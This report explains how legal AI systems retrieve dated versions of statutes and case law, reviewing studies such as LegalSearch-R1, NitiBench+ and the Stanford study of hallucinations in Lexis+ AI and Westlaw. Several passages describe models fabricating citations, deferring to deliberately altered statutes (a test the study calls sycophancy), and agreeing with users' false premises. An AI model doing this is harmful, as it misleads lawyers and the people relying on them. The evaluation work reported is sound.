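The earlier wording of section 574b is easy to reconstruct because the amending line contains both the old words and the new ones, so a program can apply it backwards to the current text. But an Act that repeals a whole section usually doesn't reprint what it removes, so someone has to trace the wording through earlier issues of the gazette. A program can also check a private archive by applying the official amendment to an old version and comparing the result with the archive's next version.

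A complete archive is possible, and one exists for Thai law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues use a collection of 394,943 dated texts for 106,041 statute sections, an average of almost four per section. The collection also comes from outside the legislature, from FourCorners, a project at a company where two of the researchers work.

### Connectors for AI systems

A downloaded copy of a database starts going out of date immediately, on top of any delay in consolidation. A connector avoids the first problem, though not the consolidation delay, by letting an AI system search the official database when a user asks a question. On 22 January 2026, GPO announced a public preview of a connector to GovInfo, its collection of federal publications. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools. According to GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal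 Data*, the preview offers basic search and retrieval, and returns the same result for the same request regardless of which model makes it.

Britain is at an earlier stage. The Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) reports that The National Archives' legislation and case law are already close to ready for use with AI. The two organisations tested a connector at an event with other departments for 40 lawyers, policymakers, data scientists and engineers. They saw early signs that AI answers improved significantly, but published no figures, and are now moving to a further test phase. The Government Digital Service chose not to build its own legal chatbot because large technology companies were already working on the problem. It thinks government would be more useful checking AI answers.

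A connector can't supply an amendment that the editors haven't yet added to the text. A live search of the consolidated United States Code in mid-July 2025 would still have returned text without the Act of 4 July. The software also has to use the right date. According to eCFR's *Developer Resources*, the eCFR interface returns three dates for each title: when the title was last amended, when its latest issue appeared, and the day to which it is up to date. A title with no amendment since March may be fully current in October, but a program that checks only the first date would treat it as out of date.

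### Case law and citators

Court decisions have no consolidated text, and an overruled opinion keeps its old wording, as *Roe v. Wade* did. To learn whether a case is still good law, lawyers use a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing the case and labels how each one treated it, such as "followed", "criticised" or "overruled". Editors or software have to analyse each new decision to assign these labels, so a citator can be late or wrong, as a consolidated statute can.

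The bulk files that GPO offers include statutes, regulations and bills, but no citator. The best-known American citators are commercial products: Shepard's (LexisNexis), KeyCite (Thomson Reuters) and BCite (Bloomberg Law). In *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (2018), the law librarian Paul Hellyer compared how well they identified later decisions that had treated an earlier case negatively. KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a quarter of these decisions, Shepard's about a third and BCite more than two thirds. The services may have improved since.

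These figures don't mean that a quarter of the cases without a warning on KeyCite are bad law. Suppose, for illustration, that later courts have overruled 5 of every 100 cases and a citator misses a quarter of those. Of the 96.25 cases left without a warning, 1.25, or about 1.3 percent, would be overruled. The risk is higher for an old case on a disputed point. A single warning label can also make a decision look less reliable than it is, because a court may reject one part of it and leave the rest intact.

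Language models can't simply take over this work, since even the best models in Zhang, Savelka and Ashley's overruling test made frequent mistakes.

A precedent can also become outdated when the legislature changes the statute it applied. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe a 2014 Thai Supreme Court decision about a woman who died without a spouse, children or parents. Her sister could not claim a lump sum from the Social Security Fund because the statute did not include siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A system that found the 2014 judgment could tell a sister today that she has no claim. A citator that follows only later judgments would not flag the change, because no court has overruled the decision.

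In Thailand, 67.1 percent of the Supreme Court's decisions cite law that had changed by September 2026. Not every change affects the result. Among the NitiBench+ questions with amended law, the rule changed in 428 and only the wording changed in 331. A retrieval system that includes judgments should therefore record which version of each provision the court applied, and check whether the rule has changed before using the judgment to answer a question about later facts.

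## Retrieving the right version and getting the model to use it

Even when a collection holds both versions of section 574b with their dates, software still has to work out which day matters for a tenant's question, find the version that applied on that day and give it to the model. The model then has to take the rule from that text, even if it learned a different one in training, and apply it to the tenant's email. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to the same wrong answer.

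### Searching by date

*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes LegalSearch-R1, a research agent for Chinese law. The agent is a language model that chooses what to search for, reads the results and searches again if needed. It searches the web for commentary and court practice. For statutes, it searches a local collection of all historical versions of 16 major Chinese laws, in which every article is labeled with the start and end dates of its validity.

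When the agent sends a query to this collection, another language model extracts any dates, article numbers and legal terms. It expands partial dates into ranges, so "2024" becomes 1 January to 31 December 2024. A date filter then removes every version whose validity window doesn't overlap the range.

Three searches rank the articles that remain. One looks for exact matches with the legal terms. Another compares the meaning of the query with the meaning of each article. The last is BM25, the word-matching search that Wang and colleagues also used, which favours articles that often contain the query's rarer words. The three methods produce scores on different scales, so the program ignores the scores and merges the ranks:

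score = 3/(60 + keyword rank) + 2/(60 + meaning rank) + 1/(60 + BM25 rank)

The 60 keeps a single first place from counting too much. First place in the keyword search adds 0.0492 to an article's score and tenth place adds 0.0429. An article near the top of all three lists will therefore outrank one that comes first in the keyword search but far down in the other two.

### How the old version can rank first

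Suppose a tenant asks, "My landlord says an objection to a notice has to be in writing. Was my email of 20 February 2025 valid?" This wording is closer to the old version of section 574b than to the new one. With some invented but plausible ranks, the scores would be:

| Version of section 574b | Keyword rank | Meaning rank | BM25 rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text form, from 1 January 2025 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3/61 + 2/64 + 1/62 = 0.0966 |
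| Written form, until 31 December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3/62 + 2/61 + 1/61 = 0.0976 |

The superseded text ranks first by a margin of 0.001. Different weights would reverse this result, but no set of weights can solve the problem in general, because the ranks measure how well a text matches the question, and two versions of a section often differ by only a few words. If the tenant had sent the email in February 2024, the written-form version would have to rank first.

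The date filter removes the wrong version before the results are ranked. For an email of February 2025, that is the written-form version, and for one of February 2024, it is the text-form version. Akarajaradwong and colleagues recommend putting the filter in the search software instead of asking the model to pick the right version. They also advise developers to keep repealed provisions in the collection, because a filter can't return them once they're deleted.

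### What a date filter can get wrong

A filter needs a precise date. In the German case about the blood sample, the law changed less than six months after the officer's order. If the query contains only the year 2017, the range covers the whole year and both versions pass the filter. If the query has no date, there is nothing to filter by. This can happen even when the user gave a date, because the agent writes its own queries and may leave the date out.

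A query that contains several dates causes a different problem. For example, a British employee might receive notice in December 2026 that expires in January 2027. The extraction step collects every date in the query, so both the old and the new unfair dismissal rules pass the filter. Choosing between them still requires knowing that the date the employment ends determines which rules apply.

Transitional rules can make the filter remove the right text. Germany's older commercial leases, for example, mostly stayed under the written-form rule throughout 2025. For a question about such a lease in June 2025, a filter that relies on the new wording's general start date would discard the version that applies. The collection would need a separate validity window for older leases. The filter also depends on editors entering the old version's end date, which they may not do until weeks after an amendment.

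A wrong date is worse than a missing one because it can make the filter remove the correct version before the model sees it. When the date is uncertain, returning the neighbouring versions as well, each labelled with its dates, and letting the model explain which one it used is probably safer.

The main example in the LegalSearch-R1 paper shows why such labels help. A couple made a handwritten will in 2001, a notarised will in 2002 and an audio-recorded will in 2004, the year both died. Under the Inheritance Law of the time, an audio recording couldn't override a notarised will. Under the Civil Code of 2021, the last will prevails. Fan and colleagues write that the filter returned the old law instead of the Code, but the paper's own record shows two articles of the Code among the results for a query dated 2004. The agent still gave the right answer. It had learned from a web search that the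 rule changed in 2021 and reasoned that the older law governed, so in this example the model's reasoning, rather than the filter, ruled out the Code.

### Training an agent to include dates

Fan and colleagues trained LegalSearch-R1 because other search agents rarely put dates in their queries. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model from 2024, and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The agent made eight attempts at each of 3,584 legal questions. An attempt earned 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong or the agent had skipped the required research plan. Each attempt then received an advantage:

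*A* = (*R* − average of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the steps of those two attempts more likely and the steps of the other six less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the agent learns nothing from the question.

The researchers added a bonus for words that the agent chose when it was unsure:

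*A*′ = *A* + min(0.1 *H*, |*A*|/2)

*H* is the entropy of the next-word probabilities at that point. The bonus is meant to help the agent learn faster when a choice is uncertain, such as whether to include a year in a query. Capping the bonus at |*A*|/2 prevents it from turning a penalty into a reward.

By the end of training, the agent used dates in its queries much more often. On the main test, it wrote 502 queries that mentioned a date, compared with 97 to 227 for the other search agents. The researchers attribute the whole difference to their training, which seems too strong because they trained the other agents on the same legal questions. The description of the statute search tool, which most of the other agents didn't have, also gives a query containing a year as its example. But the number of dated queries rose during training from about 100 to over 250 per step, so training clearly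 contributed.

The table shows results on seven tasks with 128 questions each. DeepPlanner is an agent built on the same small model but with web search only, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is a much larger model from 2025 that answered without searching. The first row shows how closely the answer matches the statute's text, and the consultation row shows a grade given by another model. The remaining rows show the percentage of correct answers.

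| Task | LegalSearch-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | DeepPlanner | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting an article as of a given date | 96.7 | 36.4 | 54.0 | 63.3 |
| Choosing the applicable article | 87.5 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 78.1 |
| Naming the criminal charge | 62.5 | 40.6 | 36.7 | 43.8 |
| Legal knowledge | 50.0 | 35.9 | 39.8 | 62.5 |
| Analysing a case | 46.1 | 31.3 | 35.2 | 50.0 |
| Legal consultation | 35.2 | 14.8 | 20.3 | 43.0 |
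| Predicting the prison term | 13.3 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Average | 55.9 | 33.9 | 39.2 | 50.6 |

Most of the lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 comes from recitation. Without that task, the averages are 49.1 and 48.4. A typical recitation question sets the date as March 2004 and asks for Article 46 of the Criminal Procedure Law as then in effect. An agent with the dated statutes mainly has to find and copy the article, while the other models had to recall the text or piece it together from web pages. Matching a far larger model on the other six tasks is still impressive for such a small model, although it relies on Qwen3-30B, which is about four times its size, to extract dates and keywords from the queries.

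Fan and colleagues also trained a version without the statute search. Its average reward levelled off at 0.47, compared with 0.56 for the full system. They didn't test the statute search with the date filter switched off, so the results don't show how much the filter contributed. The case analysis score doesn't show this either, because only 16 of those 128 questions mention a year.

The recitation task also suggested that old copies affect a model's memory. Without the statute collection, models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022 and worse on both earlier and later ones. The researchers describe those years as the models' training cutoff, but most of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the peak more likely reflects an effective cutoff well before the end of their training data.

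### The cost of reading the wrong version

*NitiBench+* isolates the effect of the version much better, because it gives the same model the same case with different texts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues first checked how often the problem could arise, and found that 50.7 percent of 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts cite law that has since changed. The share is highest in the Supreme Court and lowest, at 23.3 percent, in the court of appeal for specialised cases, partly because that court's decisions only go back to 2016. In the administrative courts, one judgment in six cites an Act that parliament has since repealed.

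The test has 1,670 cases in 17 areas of law. Anthropic's Claude models selected the decisions and extracted the facts and questions. The reference answers are passages from the judgments, and human annotators reviewed every case. Three other models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme, and the median grade was used as the score. An answer with the wrong verdict could score at most 4.

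In the main experiment, 13 open models answered each case with the provisions the court had cited. In one condition they saw the text in force on the day of the decision, and in the other they saw the text of September 2026. The researchers then had the models search for the provisions themselves, once in a collection of current law and once in a collection filtered to the day of the decision. The table shows how many points the models gained from the older text in each experiment.

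| Cited law since the decision | Cases | Gain when provisions were supplied | Gain when models searched | Verdicts matching the court, current → older text supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 487 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 60.9% → 61.2% |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 57.6% → 59.2% |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 53.9% → 58.4% |

The gain is larger for repealed law because the models with current law had no version of a repealed section to read, whereas for an amended section they had the wrong version. Without the text, they had to rely on memory or on whatever other provisions they had. The 0.79-point difference is therefore mostly due to the missing text, which supports the advice to keep repealed law in the collection.

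The quarter-point drop, out of ten, for amended law is an average of two very different groups. The current text did not lower the models' scores where the amendment changed only the wording, but it lowered them by 0.45 points where the amendment changed the rule that decided the question. Even in the second group, the verdict was often the same, and most of the loss was in the reasoning. Scoring only the verdicts would have missed much of that loss. Checking section numbers would have missed much of it too, because the models mostly cited the right sections in either condition.

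Akarajaradwong and colleagues also tested whether the size of an amendment predicts its effect. They split each version into all its sequences of three characters and computed

*d* = 1 − (sequences in both versions) / (sequences in either version),

which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with nothing in common. Larger amendments did tend to cost more, but only if they changed the rule. One small edit to the Thai Bankruptcy Act had a serious effect. The 1941 text protected buyers in good faith from "the two preceding sections", and the 1999 text protects them only from section 115. The buyer in the test case had lost his property under section 114, so the edit removed his protection. A system that skips minor edits to save effort would miss this change, and it would miss the one-line amendment to section 574b too.

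The dated search recovered less than half of the loss on amended law and about 60 percent of the loss on repealed law. The main limit was the search, which found the court's provisions 48 percent of the time in the dated collection and 40 percent in the current one. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which searched often, gained 1.51 points on repealed law from the dated collection, while models that never searched gained nothing.

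In all these experiments, the test software set the date filter to the day of the decision. No model had to find the date or choose among several, so the results show how well a dated search can work once the right date is known.

The test also requires models to apply older law, which they may have seen in training alongside its replacement. When a law is passed after the training cutoff, the model has seen only the old rule and has to apply the new one instead. *NitiBench+* supports keeping dated versions, but its 0.25-point result does not estimate how much a training cutoff lowers performance.

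### Thirty-three models with a dated search

Akarajaradwong and colleagues then ran 33 models on 500 unpublished test cases, always with the law in force on the day of the decision. The table shows some of the scores as of 13 November 2026.

| Model | From memory | With dated search | With the court's provisions supplied | Searches per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | 8.6 |
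| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.17 | 7.54 | 7.63 | 7.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 3.18 | 5.48 | 6.04 | 17.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 7.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.05 | 3.23 | 4.29 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 | 0.0 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.92 | 0.0 |

Search raised the scores of 27 of the 33 models by 0.21 to 2.60 points. The other six lost up to 0.31 points. Four of these never used the search tool, one used it in about a third of cases, and one searched regularly but couldn't use what it found.

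The best models gained relatively little because they had already learned a lot of Thai law in training. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher without search than any open model did with it. Such a model may still need retrieval for new law, because its training data may have included many of the public court decisions behind the test but can't have included a statute passed after its cutoff. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may be the more useful guide to how a model handles law it hasn't learned. It could recall little, searched almost 18 times per case, and did as well as when the researchers gave it the right provisions.

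The top of the ranking is somewhat uncertain because the grading models may favour answers written in a style like their own. The three graders come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and newer models from the same companies take the first seven places.

Several of the 33 are open models given further training on Thai or legal text, and their results bear on the choice between fine-tuning and retrieval. OpenThai 2.0 Legal stopped using the search tool, while its base model searched 2.9 times per case. With search available, it scored 0.58 points lower than its base model. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did slightly worse than its base model from memory, but it searched more (16.1 times per case instead of 10.3) and scored 0.63 points higher when both could search. These results fit the idea that fine-tuning may be better used to teach a research procedure than to teach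 the rules themselves.

Search also nearly eliminated citations to authorities that don't exist. Without the search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 fabricated none of the 6,157 sections it cited, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni fabricated 53 percent of its citations. With the tool, the fabrication rate was at or near zero for the 13 commercial models and the two DeepSeek models. The rate remained high mainly among models that rarely or never searched.

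### When the supplied text contradicts the model's memory

Even if the search returns the right version, the model may read it and still apply the old rule it learned in training. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *LawShift* to test how models that predict court judgments respond to amendments. They divided articles of Chinese criminal law into six components, including who commits the offence, what the person does, and the sentence. They defined 31 types of revision, such as widening the scope of an offence, removing a condition or raising a penalty.

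Courts have not yet decided any cases under a newly revised article, so there are no verdicts to compare predictions with. The researchers therefore used metamorphic testing, which checks whether a prediction changes in the way the revision requires. For example, if an amendment limited an offence to public officials, a model that had predicted a conviction for a shopkeeper should now predict an acquittal.

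Han and colleagues found that models were reliable when the outcome should stay the same and struggled when it should change. Their reliability in the first case is weak evidence of skill, because a model that ignored every amendment would also pass those tests. Language models adapted better only when the revision changed the sentence. All five models also did better when the facts of the case used the revised article's wording than when they paraphrased it, which suggests that the models partly matched keywords.

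In *TW-LegalBench*, a study of Taiwanese law, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the *LawShift* result to models falling back on outdated legal concepts from their training data. Both explanations may be partly right, since keyword matching and outdated memory can produce the same unchanged prediction. To be evidence that memory overrides a supplied text, the result must come from cases where the model was given the revised article and understood it.

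*NitiBench+* offers some indirect evidence against a strong effect of memory. When the models received the older text of amended law, their verdicts matched the court's 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 61.2 percent for law that had never changed. The gap should have been wider if they had often applied the current rule instead of the supplied text. But most of those 13 models had memorised hardly any Thai law, so there was little to compete with the supplied text. A famous rule that appears on thousands of web pages may be harder to override.

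Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered first from memory, then given the two acts, and then given altered copies. These copies had changes to details such as effective dates, exceptions or which act takes precedence, so that the text implied a wrong option without stating it. The prompt allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four models from 2024 and 2025. Guessing would score 25.

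| Model | From memory | With the true acts | With altered acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

Providing the true acts raised GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy from 62.6 to 92.5 percent. It still answered 7.5 percent of the questions wrongly, so relying on memory instead of the acts can explain at most that share of its answers. When given altered acts, it wrongly answered many questions that it could answer correctly from memory. Altering only a fifth of the text was enough to reduce the smaller GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy to 35.7 percent, below the 53.9 percent it scored with no text.

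Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy and argue that models should learn to reject false authorities. This is hard when the law changes, because a genuine amendment also contradicts what the model learned in training, and a changed date in a statute doesn't show whether parliament or a forger changed it. A model that rejected every text that conflicts with its training would reject the new version of section 574b. Protection has to come mainly from software outside the model that takes statutes from an official source and records the version and date of each one.

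According to the study, models are also more easily misled in law than in medicine. This holds for the two GPT-OSS models, the larger of which still answered 54.8 percent of medical questions correctly when given altered text. But Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 18.8 percent on the medical questions, and several of the smaller models did worse on those than on the legal ones. These models seem to rely on whatever text accompanies a question, whatever the subject.

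That habit is useful when the text is right, and a developer can reinforce it with standing instructions. Those for LegalSearch-R1 include today's date, a warning that the agent's knowledge of the law may be out of date, and a ban on relying on anything it did not find through its search tools. Fan and colleagues did not test the agent without these instructions, so their effect is unknown. The instructions also make the accuracy of the collection more important, because an agent that follows them has nothing to check a wrong text against.

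### Finding the step that failed

A developer can often locate an error by repeating the question and correcting one step at a time. For the email of 20 February 2025, the possible failures look like this:

| Step | What goes wrong | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Date extraction | The query contains no date, or the date of some other event | The answer becomes right when someone enters the date by hand |
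| Search | The date is right, but section 574b is not among the results | The answer becomes right when someone pastes in the section |
| Reading | The model has the new section but says that it requires written form | Ask which form the section requires before asking about the email |
| Application | The model says that text form is enough but still calls the email invalid | The stated rule is right and the result is wrong |

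The order matters because a correct date doesn't help if the search then fails. Asking only once can also mislead, since many models give different answers to the same question. Asking each version of the question several times reduces that risk.

The scores in *NitiBench+* allow a rough version of this diagnosis for whole models. The gain from giving a model the court's provisions, compared with letting it use dated search, shows what a perfect search would add. This gain is 1.06 points for Nemotron 3 Super and 0.26 for Claude Fable 5.1. With the provisions supplied, Nemotron still falls 5.71 points short of full marks and Claude 1.96. These remaining losses combine misreading, wrong application and weak argument, which better search cannot fix.

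It is harder to tell whether a model misread the law or misapplied it, because most tests grade only the final answer. LegalSearch-R1 could reproduce dated articles almost word for word but answered fewer than half of the case analysis questions correctly. This gap suggests that the errors come from misapplying the law, but doesn't establish it, because the two tasks use different questions and measures. The German results also suggest misapplication, since dated statute text led to more correct outcomes than web search but left much of the reasoning imperfect.

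A publisher should therefore find out why a sample of answers was wrong before paying for a better index. If the questions lacked dates, it can ask users when the decisive event happened. If the model had the right law but misapplied it, a stronger model will probably help more than a larger collection of statutes.

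## False citations in commercial legal research tools

Lawyers who use a commercial research tool can't look for the failed step in this way, because they can't see exactly which passages the search gave the model. They see only an answer, which looks reliable because it links to cases and statutes. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have sold such tools to American lawyers since late 2023 and have advertised retrieval as the solution to invented cases. Whether retrieval prevents a false citation depends on what is wrong with the citation.

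### Fabricated, misgrounded and overruled authorities

A fabricated citation refers to an authority that doesn't exist. The best-known examples are from *Mata v. Avianca*, where a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

A misgrounded citation refers to a real authority that doesn't support the statement attached to it. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often produce these. For example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might describe a split among the courts and cite a case that doesn't contain what the tool attributed to it.

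An overruled case is harder to spot than an invented one, because a lawyer who opens the link may find exactly the rule that the tool took from it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation doesn't make a claim reliable unless the authority supports it for the relevant jurisdiction and date, among other things. Overruled and invented cases both fail that test.

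Retrieval can prevent nearly all fabricated citations. Software can look up every citation in the publisher's database and delete those it doesn't find. In the *NitiBench+* experiments, fabrication nearly disappeared among the models that searched regularly. But the lookup confirms only that a case exists, so it can't catch misgrounded citations, where the case is real but doesn't support the claim. To catch those, a person or another model has to read the case. To catch overruled authority, the software also needs a citator's warnings. Citators attach these warnings to individual cases, so they can miss an overruled rule in a case that is itself still good law.

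### The case for "hallucination-free" citations

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) collected vendors' claims about hallucinations in their tools. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, said its assistant CoCounsel didn't make up facts because it answered from reliable legal databases or not at all.

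The reasoning behind these claims is that the tool answers only from documents its search finds, and that these documents are real because they come from the publisher's own database, so the citations must be free of hallucination.

Even when a legal research tool retrieves documents, its model can still draw on what it learned in training. Magesh and colleagues mention a report that Lexis+ AI, in 2024, cited cases dated 2025, which can't have come from a database. A model can also garble a document that it did receive. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure stating that certain deadlines are jurisdictional, which means that a court can't excuse a missed one. The rules contain no such paragraph. The idea seems to come from a 1996 bankruptcy decision in the search results, and a later Supreme Court ruling probably made that decision obsolete.

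Most documents in commercial legal research tools are real, but they can still contain false citations. Demir notes in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) that documented cases of AI errors now include judges' own orders. Sanctions decisions also repeat the invented cases at issue, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* discusses how legal databases represent those cases.

Even if both premises were true, they would show only that the cited document exists. When asked for notable opinions by the fictional judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI named a real case from Virginia in which a different judge wrote the opinion. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision on school segregation, would also be hallucination-free in this sense. LexisNexis later said that it promised linked citations free of hallucination, not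 perfection, which is a much narrower promise than most buyers probably assumed.

### How the Stanford study tested the tools

Magesh and colleagues, who work at Stanford and Yale, wrote or collected 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running them, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing questions that the tools got wrong. The set contains:

- 80 general research questions, including some from a bar exam course
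- 70 questions about differences between jurisdictions, overturned cases and recent changes in the law
- 22 questions that rest on a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

The researchers put each question to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, which searches only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents. They told it to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. This made its answers easier to compare with the others, but it may also have made GPT-4 less likely to say that it couldn't answer.

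The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect, meaning it contained any false information, or misgrounded, meaning it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it or didn't apply. They graded refusals and correct answers without citations for their key statements as incomplete. An answer was accurate if it was correct and had valid sources, even if it covered only part of the question. To check the grading, another person independently graded 48 answers and agreed with the first grade on 85.4 percent of them.

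The definition of hallucination covers more than false citations. An answer with five good citations and one false sentence counts as a hallucination, and so does a wrong answer with no citation. The rates are therefore the share of answers with at least one serious fault, not the share of citations that are false.

### The rates in 2024

The table shows the results in percent. The fourth column leaves out incomplete answers, and its figures follow from the other three.

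| Tool, as tested in spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | over 17 | about 47 | 175 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval helped. But Ask Practical Law AI kept its rate down largely by failing to answer most questions completely, and almost half of the complete answers it gave were faulty. Magesh and colleagues found that direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

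With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way for Lexis+ AI and six or seven for Westlaw, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Length may explain part of it, because a longer answer contains more statements that could be false. If every word carried the same risk, Lexis+ AI answers as long as Westlaw's would have contained an error in

1 − (1 − 0.17)^(350/219) ≈ 0.26, or 26 percent of cases.

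That would account for about half the difference.

The tools' error rates were slightly higher for questions about particular jurisdictions and times. They were also high for general questions, so changes in the law cause only some of the errors.

### Why the tools went wrong

The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and look for likely causes of the hallucinations. The table shows the percentage of each tool's hallucinated answers to which each cause contributed. An answer can have more than one cause.

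| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the relevant sources | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| Authority didn't apply | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Faulty reasoning | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Multiplying these percentages by each tool's hallucination rate gives the share of all questions affected by each cause. Inapplicable authority and poor search each affected 6 to 8 percent of questions for every tool. Faulty reasoning affected about 20 percent of questions for Westlaw but 5 percent for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's search was therefore no worse than Lexis+ AI's, and most of its extra errors came from the model's faulty reasoning about the results.

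Some of the search failures came from similar wording. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistaken beliefs in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. Other failures occurred on questions that required legal analysis before the search. One bar exam question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI searched for material on motions to dismiss and found guides on bankruptcy and patents, although the underlying issue was negligence.

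Inapplicable authority includes overruled cases and cases from the wrong court or under the wrong statute. Ask Practical Law AI stated that the "undue burden" test still governed abortion laws, nearly two years after the Supreme Court had abandoned it in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. All three articles it cited discuss the change, and one mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. Lexis+ AI presented a car-search rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overruled it. In both examples, the search had found a document that reported the change, but the tool still gave the old rule.

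In an earlier trial not counted in the rates, Lexis+ AI also gave the old abortion test and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and the company's own citator gave it a positive symbol, which would have reassured a lawyer who checked only the symbol. But the tool had taken a description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which *Dobbs* overruled, from *Reynolds*.

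Westlaw's tool had a different problem. It repeatedly stated rules from overruled or reversed cases without citing anything. In the answers that the researchers graded, it never cited a case with a red flag, the warning that at least one point in the case is no longer good law. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after the model had written its answer and left out any with a red flag. If so, the citator hid the flagged citation that would have helped a lawyer find the error.

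Many of the reasoning errors reversed what a court had decided. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* to support the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money, but the Supreme Court had held the opposite. In another answer, it said a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the cited passage only described what the game's owner had announced. The tool also said that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

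### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's research tool. Critics called this an apples-to-oranges comparison, according to a Legal Tech News report reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*, and Thomson Reuters objected that Practical Law was the wrong product to test for legal research. The criticism was partly fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times.

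Thomson Reuters granted access after the first version appeared, and the researchers ran the questions on Westlaw from 23 to 27 May. The new result was worse for the company than the old one. *AI on Trial*, Stanford HAI's summary, put Westlaw's rate at more than 34 percent when it added the tool on 30 May. The published article gives 33 percent.

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said the company's internal tests showed a lower hallucination rate. Referring to the questions meant to trick the tool, he also suggested that it could be more explicit about its limits. Those questions can't explain the result, because they make up 11 percent of the set, Westlaw's tool generally handled them well, and none of its hallucinations came from agreeing with a user's mistake.

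LexisNexis disputed the findings too, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Neither company's internal tests are public, so outsiders can't compare them with the study. A stronger objection is that the questions were harder than typical legal research. Magesh and colleagues concede that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use. They wanted to test the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and hard but realistic questions are enough for that.

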